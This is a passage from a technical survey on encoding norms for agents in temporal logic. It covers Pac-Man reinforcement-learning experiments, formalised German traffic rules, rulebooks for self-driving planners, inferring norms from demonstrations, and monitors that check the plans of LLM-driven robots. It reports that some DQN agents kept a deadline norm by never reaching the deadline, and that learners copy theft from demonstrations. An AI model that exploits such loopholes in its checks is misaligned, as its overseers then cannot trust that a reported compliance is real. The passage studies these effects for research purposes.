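| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| Vegan, hungry and penalty | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% |
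| Vegan, hungry and penalty | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Vegan and hungry, blue allowed | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% |
| Vegan and hungry, blue allowed | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% |

The PPO agents did almost exactly what the norms require. They ate one ghost in time and then stopped, eating a second in only 5.6 per cent of games. With the penalty norm added, they almost always gave up a turn after eating a ghost.

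The DQN agents kept the hungry norm in 59 per cent of games but ate a ghost in at most 9 per cent, so in about half of all games they kept the norm without eating one. The formula allows this because it is violated only if Pac-Man reaches 100 points without having eaten a ghost, so a game that ends below 100 points cannot violate it. The agents' average score was 44. It is unclear from the published figures whether they held back to avoid the penalty or were caught early. The same loophole exists whenever the agent can influence whether the deadline arrives, which it cannot do when the deadline is a fixed time such as noon.

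The poor result may also be due more to the penalties than to DQN itself. Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties for this set of norms using PPO, then trained DQN with the same penalties. When they added the penalty norm, which makes the task no easier, and used the penalties found for the enlarged set, DQN broke the hungry norm in only 12 per cent of games.

They also trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of the 83 features. The agents had little trouble with the vegan norm, eating about one forbidden ghost in 1,100 games. The vegetarian norms were harder, because both ghosts turn pale when scared and are difficult to tell apart. With only the hungry norm, the agents broke it in 14 per cent of games. Training failed for the sets that combine the vegan and hungry norms. The vegan penalty comes as soon as the agent eats a ghost, but the hungry penalty comes at 100 points, long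 after the agent missed its chance to eat one. This delay makes it hard for the agent to learn that it should have accepted the vegan penalty to avoid the hungry one.

The labelling function still took the facts from the game itself, and the network received the automaton states along with the picture, so even these agents did not have to recognise violations from the images. Neufeld and colleagues point out that a labelling function learned from images would make mistakes, so agents would receive some penalties they did not deserve and avoid some they did.

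### How the methods compare

The highest possible score without eating ghosts is 1,370 in the larger maze and 995 in the smaller one.

| Method | Form of the norm | Maze | Ghosts per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | examples | larger | 0.03 | – | 1,269 |
| Supervisor | defeasible deontic logic | larger | 0.04 | 91% | 1,210 |
| Policy fixes, four steps | answer-set program | larger | 0.02 | 95% | 1,262 |
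| Policy fixes, later test | answer-set program | smaller | 0.19 | 88% | 793 |
| Policy fixes with deep learning | answer-set program | smaller | 0.06 | 89% | 825 |
| Penalties, DQN | LTLf | smaller | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Penalties, PPO | LTLf | smaller | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |

The 2026 agents have the fewest violations, even though they play in the smaller maze, where ghosts are harder to avoid. But the table lists policy fixes twice, with 0.02 ghosts per game in Adam and Eiter's own test and 0.19 in the one by Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, so changing the maze and agent can matter as much as changing the method. The supervised agent trained for 250 games, whereas the 2026 agents trained for at least 2.5 million steps, or tens of thousands of games. The methods with planners need less training but more prior knowledge, because somebody has to write a model of the game.

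The comparison is also a weak test of temporal logic, because the norm that all the methods share, "Eat no ghost", needs no memory and so gives LTLf no advantage. The hungry norm does need memory, but only the 2026 system has attempted it.

### The car that stays parked

Neufeld and colleagues had computed the merchant's penalties from a strict ranking of norms, but in 2026 they argued against such rankings. Their example is a self-driving car whose highest norm is to avoid collisions. Because driving always carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage, however small the risk and whatever its passenger wants. The car will also break any lower norm to make a collision slightly less likely.

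The over-cautious Pac-Man that obeyed its norm and lost every game is a similar case. But the argument depends on how one states the norm. If the norm requires a car to keep the probability of a collision below one in a million, the kind of condition Makarova and Abbas use, the car could leave the garage even under a strict ranking. The designer would then have to choose the threshold.

Neufeld and colleagues soften the ranking instead. They rate each trained policy by

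ζ = E[score / highest possible score] + Σ b^w(i) · E[1 − violationsᵢ / most possible violationsᵢ],

where w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms, and b is a number of at least 1. Two norms may share a rank. The agent never sees ζ, which only serves to choose between combinations of penalties. If b is large enough, the policy with the highest rating is the one that a strict ranking would choose. If b is close to 1, all norms and the score count about equally. Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10.

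In their results for the hungry and vegan norms with the blue ghost allowed, the choice of b determines which agents have the higher rating. The PPO agents in the table break the hungry norm in 4.8 per cent of games and eat 0.40 forbidden ghosts per game. DQN agents trained with another set of penalties break the hungry norm in 7.8 per cent of games but eat only 0.05 forbidden ghosts per game. The hungry norm has rank 2 and can be broken once, while the ban on eating forbidden ghosts has rank 1 and can be broken twice. Compared with DQN, PPO therefore gains about 0.029b² on the hungry norm and loses about 0.174b on the ban, so it has the higher rating only if b is above roughly 5.9. Neufeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied b for the penalties in their search. Larger values barely improved compliance with the hungry norm and made compliance with the ban much worse.

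For the car, b determines how much collision risk is acceptable. Suppose that a completed trip earns the full score, staying in the garage earns none, and a collision can happen at most once. If avoiding collisions is the only norm and has rank 1, driving rates higher than staying in the garage whenever the risk of a collision is below 1/b. With b = 10, driving would rate higher even at a risk of almost 10 per cent per trip. To keep the acceptable risk below one in a million, b would have to be a million.

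## Traffic rules for automated vehicles

Traffic rules already exist as written law, whereas researchers invented the norms for the merchant and for Pac-Man and could pick ones that suited their formulas. Many traffic rules concern distances, speeds and durations. A group at the Technical University of Munich has translated parts of German traffic law into temporal logic, drawing on the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) covers motorways, and *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) covers intersections.

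### From a paragraph to a formula

Section 4(1) of the StVO requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to be able to stop even if it brakes suddenly. It gives no distance. Maierhofer and colleagues first restate each rule in more precise ordinary language, so that lawyers can check it, and only then define the atomic facts and write the formula. In their restatement, the automated vehicle must be able to avoid a collision even if one or several vehicles ahead suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the automated vehicle must restore a safe distance within a fixed time. With the time they chose, the formula is

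G ((same_lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬ONCE[0, 3 s] (cut_in ∧ PREVIOUSLY ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance).

ONCE[0, 3 s] means "at some point in the last three seconds", and PREVIOUSLY refers to the step before. The part in the inner brackets is true only at the step when a cut-in begins, so the duty to keep a safe distance lapses for three seconds from that step. A monitor checks the formula separately for every other vehicle within sensor range, so a cut-in by one car lifts the duty only toward that car.

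The fact "safe_distance" depends on an equation. The gap has to exceed

v²/(2b) − v′²/(2b′) + v·t,

where v is the automated vehicle's speed, b is the hardest it can brake and t is its reaction time. The speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead are v′ and b′. The first two terms are the two braking distances, and the third is how far the automated vehicle travels before it starts to brake.

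Someone had to settle all of the following before a computer could apply the paragraph:

| Question | Choice |
|---|---|
| How hard might the vehicle ahead brake? | 10.5 m/s² |
| How hard can the automated vehicle brake? | 10 m/s² |
| How fast does it react? | in 0.3 s |
| Who shares its lane? | anyone partly in it, including a vehicle straddling two lanes |
| When does a cut-in begin? | when a vehicle straddling the lanes is heading towards the automated vehicle's path |
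| How long may recovery take? | 3 s |
| What does "as a rule" exempt? | only cut-ins |

If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a person, it is 32.1 metres. The same paragraph therefore requires very different distances depending on who is driving.

### Durations and quantities

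Many researchers have written traffic rules in plain LTL, including Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020). Maierhofer and colleagues object that LTL cannot model a duration. If every step lasts a tenth of a second, a chain of thirty "next" operators can express "for three seconds", but the formula is wrong for a sensor that records at a different rate. Metric temporal logic (MTL) instead attaches time intervals to the operators. G[0, 3 s] φ means φ holds throughout the next three seconds, and F[0, 3 s] φ means φ holds at some point during them.

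The stop-sign rule needs such an interval:

G ((crosses_line ∧ stop_sign ∧ ¬traffic_light) → ONCE G[0, 3 s] (line_ahead ∧ standing)).

The StVO requires drivers at a stop sign to stop and give way. The formal rule requires a vehicle to have stood in front of the line for three seconds at some point before crossing it. The three seconds are again a choice made in the formalisation. Without a minimum duration, stopping for an instant would satisfy the rule.

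An MTL formula is still only true or false, so being ten centimetres too close counts the same as being ten metres too close. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this suits motion planning badly, because an optimisation program needs to know how far a manoeuvre is from compliance. Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces atomic facts with inequalities of the form p ≥ 0, where p is a real-valued quantity such as "gap minus safe distance". Each formula then has a degree of satisfaction, usually called its robustness, at every time t:

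- The degree of p ≥ 0 is the value of p at t.
- The degree of ¬φ is minus the degree of φ.
- The degree of φ ∧ ψ is the smaller of the two degrees, and that of φ ∨ ψ is the larger.
- The degree of G φ is the smallest degree that φ has from t onwards, and that of F φ is the largest. If the operator has an interval, only times in that interval count.
- For φ U ψ, one takes each possible time for ψ and finds the smallest among the degree of ψ then and the degrees of φ before then. The degree of φ U ψ is the largest of these results.

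A formula with a positive degree is true, and one with a negative degree is false.

In the following invented record, a car travelling at a steady 30 m/s begins to cut in at second 1, and the automated vehicle slows down behind it:

| Second | Own speed (m/s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 12.0 | 17.9 | −5.9 |
| 2 | 31 | 10.5 | 14.5 | −4.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 10.0 | 11.1 | −1.1 |
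| 4 | 29 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 29 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

Without the exception, "always keep a safe distance" has a degree of −5.9, the worst margin in the record. With the exception, seconds 1 to 4 do not count, so the degree is 3.6 and the vehicle has followed the rule. If it had slowed only to 31 m/s and stayed at that speed, the gap at second 5 would be 7.5 metres and the degree would be −7.0.

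The degree of a G formula depends only on the worst moment. Halder and colleagues give the example of two overtaking vehicles that stray equally far out of their lane. Both manoeuvres have the same degree, although only one vehicle returns to its lane. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum cleaner had the opposite problem, since it counted how long a violation lasted but not how bad it was. Halder and colleagues account for both severity and duration by adding a duration term, whose weight the designer chooses.

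The degree of a conjunction also depends on the units. If a vehicle is 3 metres too close and 2 m/s too fast, the conjunction of the two rules has a degree of −3. With speeds in km/h, the excess is 7.2 and the degree is −7.2. Joining rules about different quantities in one formula therefore makes their comparison depend on an arbitrary choice of units, which is a reason to keep them separate and rank them.

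### How people score

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway formulas against more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasts only several seconds. The shares of highD vehicles that complied were:

| Rule | Complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
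| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| All rules together | 36.6% |

All vehicles complied with three further rules, about stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but the recordings contained no situations that tested them.

The violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 1.8 per cent broke more than one. The overall score is therefore low because most drivers broke exactly one rule within a few seconds, not because a reckless minority broke many.

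A norm still holds when people violate it, so these rates do not show that the formulas are wrong. Drivers may be breaking norms they recognise, or the formulas may differ from what drivers and the police regard as the rule. The first explanation is more plausible for safe distance. The formula assumes a reaction time shorter than any human driver's, so anyone who violated it was much too close by human standards. It is less clear which explanation fits the speed rule, because the rule has no tolerance and a lorry limited to 80 km/h violates it at 81 km/h. The score for traffic flow is high partly because a vehicle counts as slow only if it is at least 54 km/h below its permitted speed.

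The stop-sign rule shows how a compliance rate can mislead. Maierhofer and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of vehicles complied at two German intersections in the inD drone recordings. But most of the compliant vehicles never passed a stop sign, so they satisfied the formula automatically. If one vehicle in five had passed a stop sign, a 90 per cent rate would mean that half of those drivers broke the rule. The violators typically rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just beyond it.

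An automated vehicle that strictly obeys traffic law will behave differently from much of the traffic around it. Maierhofer and colleagues expect little disruption, because automated vehicles react faster and can keep a legal distance without leaving large gaps. That argument does not apply to speed. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a motorway with a limit of 65 mph on which most people drive at 80. Either obeying the limit or matching the speed of traffic could increase the risk of an accident.

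### Rulebooks

The formulas for single rules don't specify which rule gives way when two conflict. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. It defines a rule as any function that assigns a number to a course of events, with 0 for full compliance and larger numbers for worse violations. A speed limit might count the seconds above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some of them. The merchant's norms had a strict ranking, but two rules in a rulebook may also have equal rank or no ranking relative to each other.

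One course of events x is at least as good as another, y, if every rule that x violates more than y is outweighed by a higher-priority rule that x violates less. Suppose that a broken-down van blocks part of the lane, and the lane is bounded by a solid line. The car has four options, adapted from an example by Censi and colleagues:

| Path | Blocked | Too close to the van | Crosses the line | Length |
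|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the van | yes | yes | no | shortest |
| b: squeeze past within the lane | no | yes | no | short |
| c: cross the line | no | no | yes | longer |
| d: cross it in a wide arc | no | no | yes | longest |

Getting past has the highest priority and taking a short path the lowest. Keeping clear of the van and staying within the line rank in between, with neither above the other. Path a is the worst because it is the only one that is blocked. Path c is better than d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. Paths b and c are incomparable because b is worse on clearance, c is worse on the line, and no higher-priority rule distinguishes them.

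This differs from a tie, which making b slightly shorter would break in b's favour. Shortening b would not decide the matter here, because path length ranks below both of the rules in dispute. The rulebook eliminates a and d and leaves the choice between b and c to whoever refines it. The car squeezes past if the line has priority over clearance, and crosses the line if clearance has priority. Censi and colleagues obtained these two behaviours when they ran both versions in the planner for nuTonomy's test car.

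In another of their experiments, such a choice determines which vehicle the car hits. The planner infers that two vehicles have suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and that the car cannot stop in time. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle at a lower speed. If avoiding collisions that are the car's fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, it stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, at a higher speed but without being at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that regulations, not engineers, should set such priorities after public debate.

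Their production rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

A planner eventually needs a complete order, but a strict one is brittle when violations are real-valued. Halder and colleagues compare the violation scores (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), with the more important rule first. A strict ranking prefers the first pair because its score on the first rule is 0.001 lower, although it is far worse on the second rule. They therefore sort violations into a few bands and ignore differences within a band.

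Bands also make it easy to turn a ranking into a single score. In their example of a broken-down vehicle, collision has one band above zero, lack of progress six and leaving the lane three. The score is

32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane,

so even the worst combination of lower-priority violations, 4 × 6 + 3 = 27, is less than one collision. The best manoeuvre passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, with a score of 5. Staying in the lane behind the obstacle scores 20, and colliding with it scores 48.

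This calculation takes almost no time, whereas two of the merchant's penalties took hours to compute. But it preserves the ranking only if the planner knows what will happen. A 10 per cent chance of a collision raises the expected score by 3.2, less than the 4 points for a single band of progress, so a planner that minimised the expected score would take that risk.

### When other drivers are uncertain

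Wongpiromsarn extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes by giving each rule a measure of risk and a threshold. The measure could be the expected violation, the worst case, or the level that the violation exceeds only with a given small probability. Any risk below the threshold counts as zero, so lower-priority rules can still affect the decision. This addresses the problem of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because driving always carries some risk.

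In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. With probability 0.001 someone steps into the road whatever the car does. With probability 0.009 someone crosses if the car slows down at all, taking this as an invitation, and with probability 0.01 someone crosses only if it brakes hard. The violation of the collision rule is the square of the speed at impact:

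| Manoeuvre | Chance of collision | Violation if it happens | Expected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.001 | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow down gently | 0.01 | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve by 1 metre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing down gently increases the expected violation almost eightfold because it changes what the pedestrians do. It is still the best option for a designer who considers only the worst case and sets the threshold between 175 and 225. The car should keep going if a collision probability of 0.001 is acceptable, and otherwise brake or swerve, depending on how much deviation from the lane the designer tolerates. The same rules in the same order can therefore justify any of the four manoeuvres. The example clarifies the choice but does not test a planner, because the probabilities are invented and the car has only four options.

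Manas and Paschke (2026) report the strongest test of a planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty*. Their planner computes a path for the next three seconds, follows it for a tenth of a second, then plans again. When another driver's behavior is uncertain, the planner receives several predictions, such as "yields" and "drives on", and looks for one path that is acceptable under all of them.

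The path must satisfy hard constraints, such as a minimum clearance of 1.5 metres and a speed limit of 25 m/s, under every prediction. Soft rules include a preferred clearance of 6 metres, yielding at intersections and not overtaking in restricted zones. The penalty for breaking a soft rule grows with the square of the shortfall. If the planner finds no solution, it drops most of the soft terms and tries again with the hard constraints. If that also fails, it performs an emergency manoeuvre, which avoids normative deadlock.

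Manas and Paschke simulated six motorway and intersection scenarios 50 times each, for 300 runs per method. A run counted as a success if the car came close to its goal at a reasonable speed without a collision, a recorded violation or a planning failure.

| Method | Success | Violations | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and soft rules | 99.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard rules only | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |
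| Soft rules only | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| Most likely prediction only, no STL rules | 39.3% | 18.7% | 15.3% |

The comparison between hard and soft rules is the most informative, because those planners are otherwise the same. In a difficult left turn, the planner with only soft rules always reached its goal, but it broke a rule in 38 per cent of runs and collided in 18 per cent because it accepted less clearance to make progress. Adding soft rules to the hard ones mainly improved driving quality, and the average minimum clearance rose from 4.4 to 5.9 metres. Two published planners that also consider uncertain behaviour succeeded in only 45 and 49 per cent of runs, but most of their failures came from exceeding the limit on computing time, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well they follow rules.

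The experiment recorded no violations in 300 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.3 per cent per run, and each run lasted at most eight seconds. The hard constraints protect the car only if one of the predictions is right. Planning took 111 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 100 milliseconds between decisions. The hard rules, which cover clearance and speed, are also among the simplest in traffic law because a monitor can check them one moment at a time. The experiment did not include the three-second stop or the recovery after a cut-in, which both require the car to remember what happened earlier.

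## Obtaining formulas and weights from demonstrations and written rules

Someone has to supply temporal formulas, and often their weights, before an agent can plan or learn to obey them. Engineers and lawyers had to make several debatable choices to formalize one paragraph of traffic law. Kasenberg doubts that designers can do this for every norm, because people have too many norms, and norms differ between cultures and change over time. Researchers have therefore tried to obtain norms from the behaviour of those who follow them and from rules already written in ordinary language.

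### Weights from behaviour

When norms conflict, people's choices show which norm matters more to them. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) use this in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* to infer the weights for their weighted-norm planner from demonstrations. The designer supplies the formulas, and a program searches for the weights that best explain the demonstrator's choices.

The program works in the product MDP, so each state s includes the states of the norms' automata. It compares two policies. The observed policy π_o gives equal probability to every action that the demonstrator took at least once in s. The other policy follows from a candidate list of weights w:

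π_w(a | s) = exp(−β V_w(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−β V_w(s, b)).

Here V_w(s, a) is the expected violation cost, under the weights w, of doing a in s and acting optimally afterwards. A larger β makes π_w favour the lowest-cost actions more strongly. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid the optimal policy because it gives some actions zero probability, which would leave the next quantity undefined.

The relative entropy measures how badly π_w predicts the observed actions in a state:

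D_w(s) = Σ_a π_o(a | s) log (π_o(a | s) / π_w(a | s)).

If the demonstrator always goes north in some state and π_w gives north a probability of 0.9, D_w(s) is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69. The program minimises the discounted sum

E[D_w(s₀) + γD_w(s₁) + γ²D_w(s₂) + …]

over all non-negative weights that add up to 1. It adjusts the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the sum.

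The test took place on a grid of 3 × 3 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and wants to spend its time in the top-left corner, the "good" cell. The "bad" cell lies directly between the two. Each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in another direction, so even a path beside the bad cell carries some risk. The norms are G good and G ¬bad. Kasenberg and Scheutz also gave the program the two opposite norms, G ¬good and G bad, to see whether it would ignore them. For each of four sets of weights, it saw ten runs of ten steps:

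| Demonstrator's route | True weights: G good, G ¬bad | Recovered: G good, G ¬bad | Recovered: G ¬good, G bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight through the bad cell | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0, 0 |
| through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002, 0 |
| along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0, 0.019 |
| stays away from both cells | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066, 0 |

In the first three cases, an agent with the recovered weights behaved exactly like the demonstrator, even in cells that the demonstrator never visited. In the last case, the program gave no weight to reaching the good cell and some weight to avoiding it, and the resulting policy was wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of β caused the error. However, a demonstrator who would like to reach the good cell but considers the risk too great also behaves much like one who dislikes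 the cell.

The recovered weights can be far from the demonstrator's even when the behaviour matches. In the first case, the demonstrator cares equally about both norms, but the recovered weights make the good cell twice as important as the bad one. This has no effect on this grid, because any agent that weights the bad cell less than about 1.82 times as heavily as the good one takes the same route. It could matter elsewhere, for example if the agent had to choose between four steps in a bad area and a detour that delays its arrival in the good cell by three steps. Ignoring discounting, the demonstrator's weights give the bad area a penalty of 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the detour 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the demonstrator takes the detour. With the recovered weights, the penalties are 1.33 and 2.00, so the learner goes through the bad area.

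More varied demonstrations would narrow the range of possible weights, and Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that an agent could invent new dilemmas and ask people what they would do. In the test, however, the demonstrations came from their own planner, which always acts optimally and measures violations exactly as the program assumes, whereas people don't reliably do either. The method's running time, like the planner's, grows exponentially with the number of norms, which the researchers say makes it impractical for real systems.

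### Formulas from behaviour

A year earlier, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had tried to recover the formula itself. Many formulas are true of any given behaviour. "Always true", for example, is satisfied whatever anyone does, so it explains nothing. The program therefore scores a formula φ by

Viol_φ(observed behaviour) − Viol_φ(random behaviour),

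where Viol is the discounted number of steps one has to delete to satisfy φ. A very negative score means that the demonstrator kept φ much better than chance would. "Always true" scores zero.

A long enough formula can fit almost any record, so the program also minimizes the number of symbols in the formula. It returns every formula that no other formula beats on both fit and length, and the designer chooses among them. It searches using genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the better formulas.

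In one test, the agent could try to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. The demonstrator followed G good, tried at every step and succeeded once in thirty steps. When the program used only the states, it usually returned "always false", because the agent had almost never reached a good one. When it also used the agent's actions, it returned G good in all 20 runs.

In the other test, a vacuum cleaner followed the formula G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". In every run, the program instead returned the shorter formulas G roomClean and G F roomClean. G F roomClean also fits better than the true formula, and Kasenberg and Scheutz say that G roomClean arguably describes the behaviour better, because it leads to the same actions in this room. But the returned formulas are different norms from the original, because they require a result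 rather than an activity. If the robot had a mop that cleans faster, G roomClean would let it use the mop, while the original formula would keep it vacuuming.

Some of the results are also easy to misread. Two runs returned G F (undock U roomClean), which is logically equivalent to G F roomClean because "undock until clean" is already true whenever the room is clean. The formula therefore doesn't require leaving the charger, although it appears to. The longer version was kept because its computed score was better by 0.0003.

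The action-based version took about nine hours with 77 states. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) limits the search to formulas built from common templates and estimates how probable each one is.

### Habits that look like duties

A program that infers norms from behaviour cannot distinguish a duty from a shared habit. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) applied formula inference to agents that followed no norms and only pursued random rewards on a 4 × 4 grid. In many of the 50 trials, an agent that obeyed the inferred formula earned nearly as much reward as the original agent. They consider this a strength, since the method can predict agents whether or not they follow norms. But it also means that finding a formula is not evidence that the demonstrator was following a norm.

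The newer method of Scheutz and Little uses a simple rule to infer explicit obligations and permissions. If all observed agents take the same action in a state, that action is obligatory. If they take different actions, each is permitted. Actions that no agent takes are forbidden unless there is evidence to the contrary. A second program compares the agents' routes and extracts more general duties, such as F O has(agent, basket), which means "at some point the agent ought to have a basket".

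In a simulated supermarket, an agent restricted in this way learned quickly and broke no norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an "obligatory" action may only have been the best one available. If every shopper turns left at the entrance because the milk is there, the learner concludes that turning left is a duty. The learner also mistakes permitted actions for forbidden ones when people rarely take them. A driver who learned from people who always waited at red lights would conclude that turning right on red was forbidden.

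Bad examples are a problem for every method that learns from demonstrations. Arnold and colleagues describe a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and a penalty of 100 for being caught stealing it. Stealing has a higher expected value than buying if the risk of being caught is below 30 per cent, and a learner that watches agents steal will learn to steal too.

### Are rewards enough?

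Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, rather than a formula, from behaviour. Arnold and colleagues argued in 2017 that it cannot produce an ethical agent by itself, partly because rewards cannot represent norms that depend on the past, and partly because an agent trained this way cannot account for its actions.

Their example for the first claim has three states and can be pictured as a robot carrying meals from the kitchen through a corridor to the ward and back. In the corridor, it has to turn one way if it came from the kitchen and the other way if it came from the ward. For any reward on states and actions, some policy that always turns the same way in the corridor is optimal, and that policy is wrong half the time. A reward can make alternating optimal too, but only by making both turns equally good, so it doesn't distinguish the right turn from the wrong one.

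The 2018 paper tests a more realistic case, in which a care robot should give care if the patient's last signal was consent, but not if it was a withdrawal of consent. Each signal has a probability of 0.1 per step, and the state records only the current signals. In each of 500 trials, a robot trained by inverse reinforcement learning did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 per cent of steps, which is about as good as guessing.

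One can add the patient's current preference to the state, as a restraining bolt would, by using a two-state automaton to record it. A reward of 1 for acting on that preference then represents the norm exactly. The claim that rewards cannot represent such norms is therefore true for rewards on the original states but not for rewards on the product MDP.

Kasenberg and colleagues anticipate this reply and object that designers who do not yet know the norm cannot know which bit to add, and that recording the whole history would be hopeless because no history ever occurs twice. Inferring a formula solves this in principle, because the formula's automaton stores exactly the information needed to apply the norm. But they concede that other methods could learn a suitable memory along with a reward, for instance by using a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next.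 They also did not show that their own method can find the consent norm, and they expected the search to take a long time. The consent norm has 15 symbols, three times as many as the vacuum cleaner's formula that the program failed to recover.

The argument against relying on learned rewards therefore depends more on accountability. Arnold and colleagues point out that a person in a queue can say what they are doing, why ("I need a ticket") and what rule applies. Two nurses may respond to a patient in pain differently, one by calling a doctor and the other by holding the patient's hand, and still follow the same norm. A learned reward contains the preferences but not these explanations, so when the robot errs, nobody can find the mistaken rule and correct it.

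This is a good argument against a reward stored in a large neural network, but a weaker one against a reward attached to a small automaton, which people can read and edit much like a formula. If the apprentice in the shop had learned to steal, someone could notice this in an explicit formula and delete the norm. But a formula can also mislead its readers, as the vacuum cleaner's superfluous "undock" shows. Formulas are also only as clear as the facts they use, such as "consent given", which a designer still has to define.

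### From English to formulas

Many norms already exist in words, and language models can translate them. An early example is the system of Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, for robots whose plans come from a language model. The translation has four steps:

1. Find the phrases that refer to things or events, such as "the pie".
2. Match each phrase to an atomic fact in the robot's vocabulary.
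3. Translate the sentence with placeholders, so that "don't do A before B" becomes a formula about A and B.
4. Put the facts back in place of the placeholders.

An expert may then check the formula. A monitor follows its automaton while the robot acts, blocks any step that would break the rule, and tells the language model why so that it can plan again. Yang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on simulated household tasks, each with one to five rules. In one set, all the rules concerned the order in which to enter four rooms. In the other they also concerned objects:

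| Method | Rooms: no violation | Rooms: task done | Objects: no violation | Objects: task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules not given | 38% | 90% | 30% | 94% |
| Rules given in English | 56% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Formulas, unchecked | 84% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| Formulas, checked by experts | 100% | 98% | 100% | 98% |

The second method still avoided violations in only 54 and 62 per cent of runs after experts reworded the rules to match the formulas, so ambiguous English was not the main reason it did badly. The design nearly guaranteed the perfect score in the last row, since the monitor received all the facts from the simulator and could block every violation. In the third row, which is more informative about translation, wrong formulas let the robot break real rules and kept it from finishing tasks that those rules allowed.

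### A prohibition that became a command

Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". The formula they give for it amounts to

¬holding_pie U salmon_in_freezer.

This has the same fault as the strong "until" in the hospital rule, because it requires the salmon to end up in the freezer. Elsewhere in the same paper, similar sentences correctly receive the weak W:

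| What the robot does | English rule | Formula with U | Formula with W |
|---|---|---|---|
| puts the fish away, then takes the pie | kept | true | true |
| takes the pie first | broken | false | false |
| touches neither | kept | false | true |

The last row matters in practice because the monitor lets the robot stop only when its formulas are satisfied. A robot asked only to fetch a book would also have to put the salmon away before it could finish, so the prohibition would become an extra task.

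The formula also has "freezer" where the sentence has "fridge". Unless "freezer" is the robot's term for the fridge, a robot that puts the fish in the fridge and then takes the pie obeys the person but violates the formula. A robot that puts the fish in the freezer first satisfies the formula but disobeys the person. Checking the logic would not reveal this error, because the formula is grammatical and consistent.

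### Rules that depend on the surroundings

While the safety chip translates specific instructions, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) starts from general rules that mention no place or object, such as "do not harm humans". Its system, RoboGuard, gives a separate language model the rules, a list of the robot's possible actions and a current map of people, objects and regions. The model reasons through each rule and writes a formula for it. For example, if the map showed someone working under a ladder in region 2, the rule against harm might become G ¬goto(region_2). An automaton then checks the robot's plan against all the formulas together, and RoboGuard replaces the plan if it fails.

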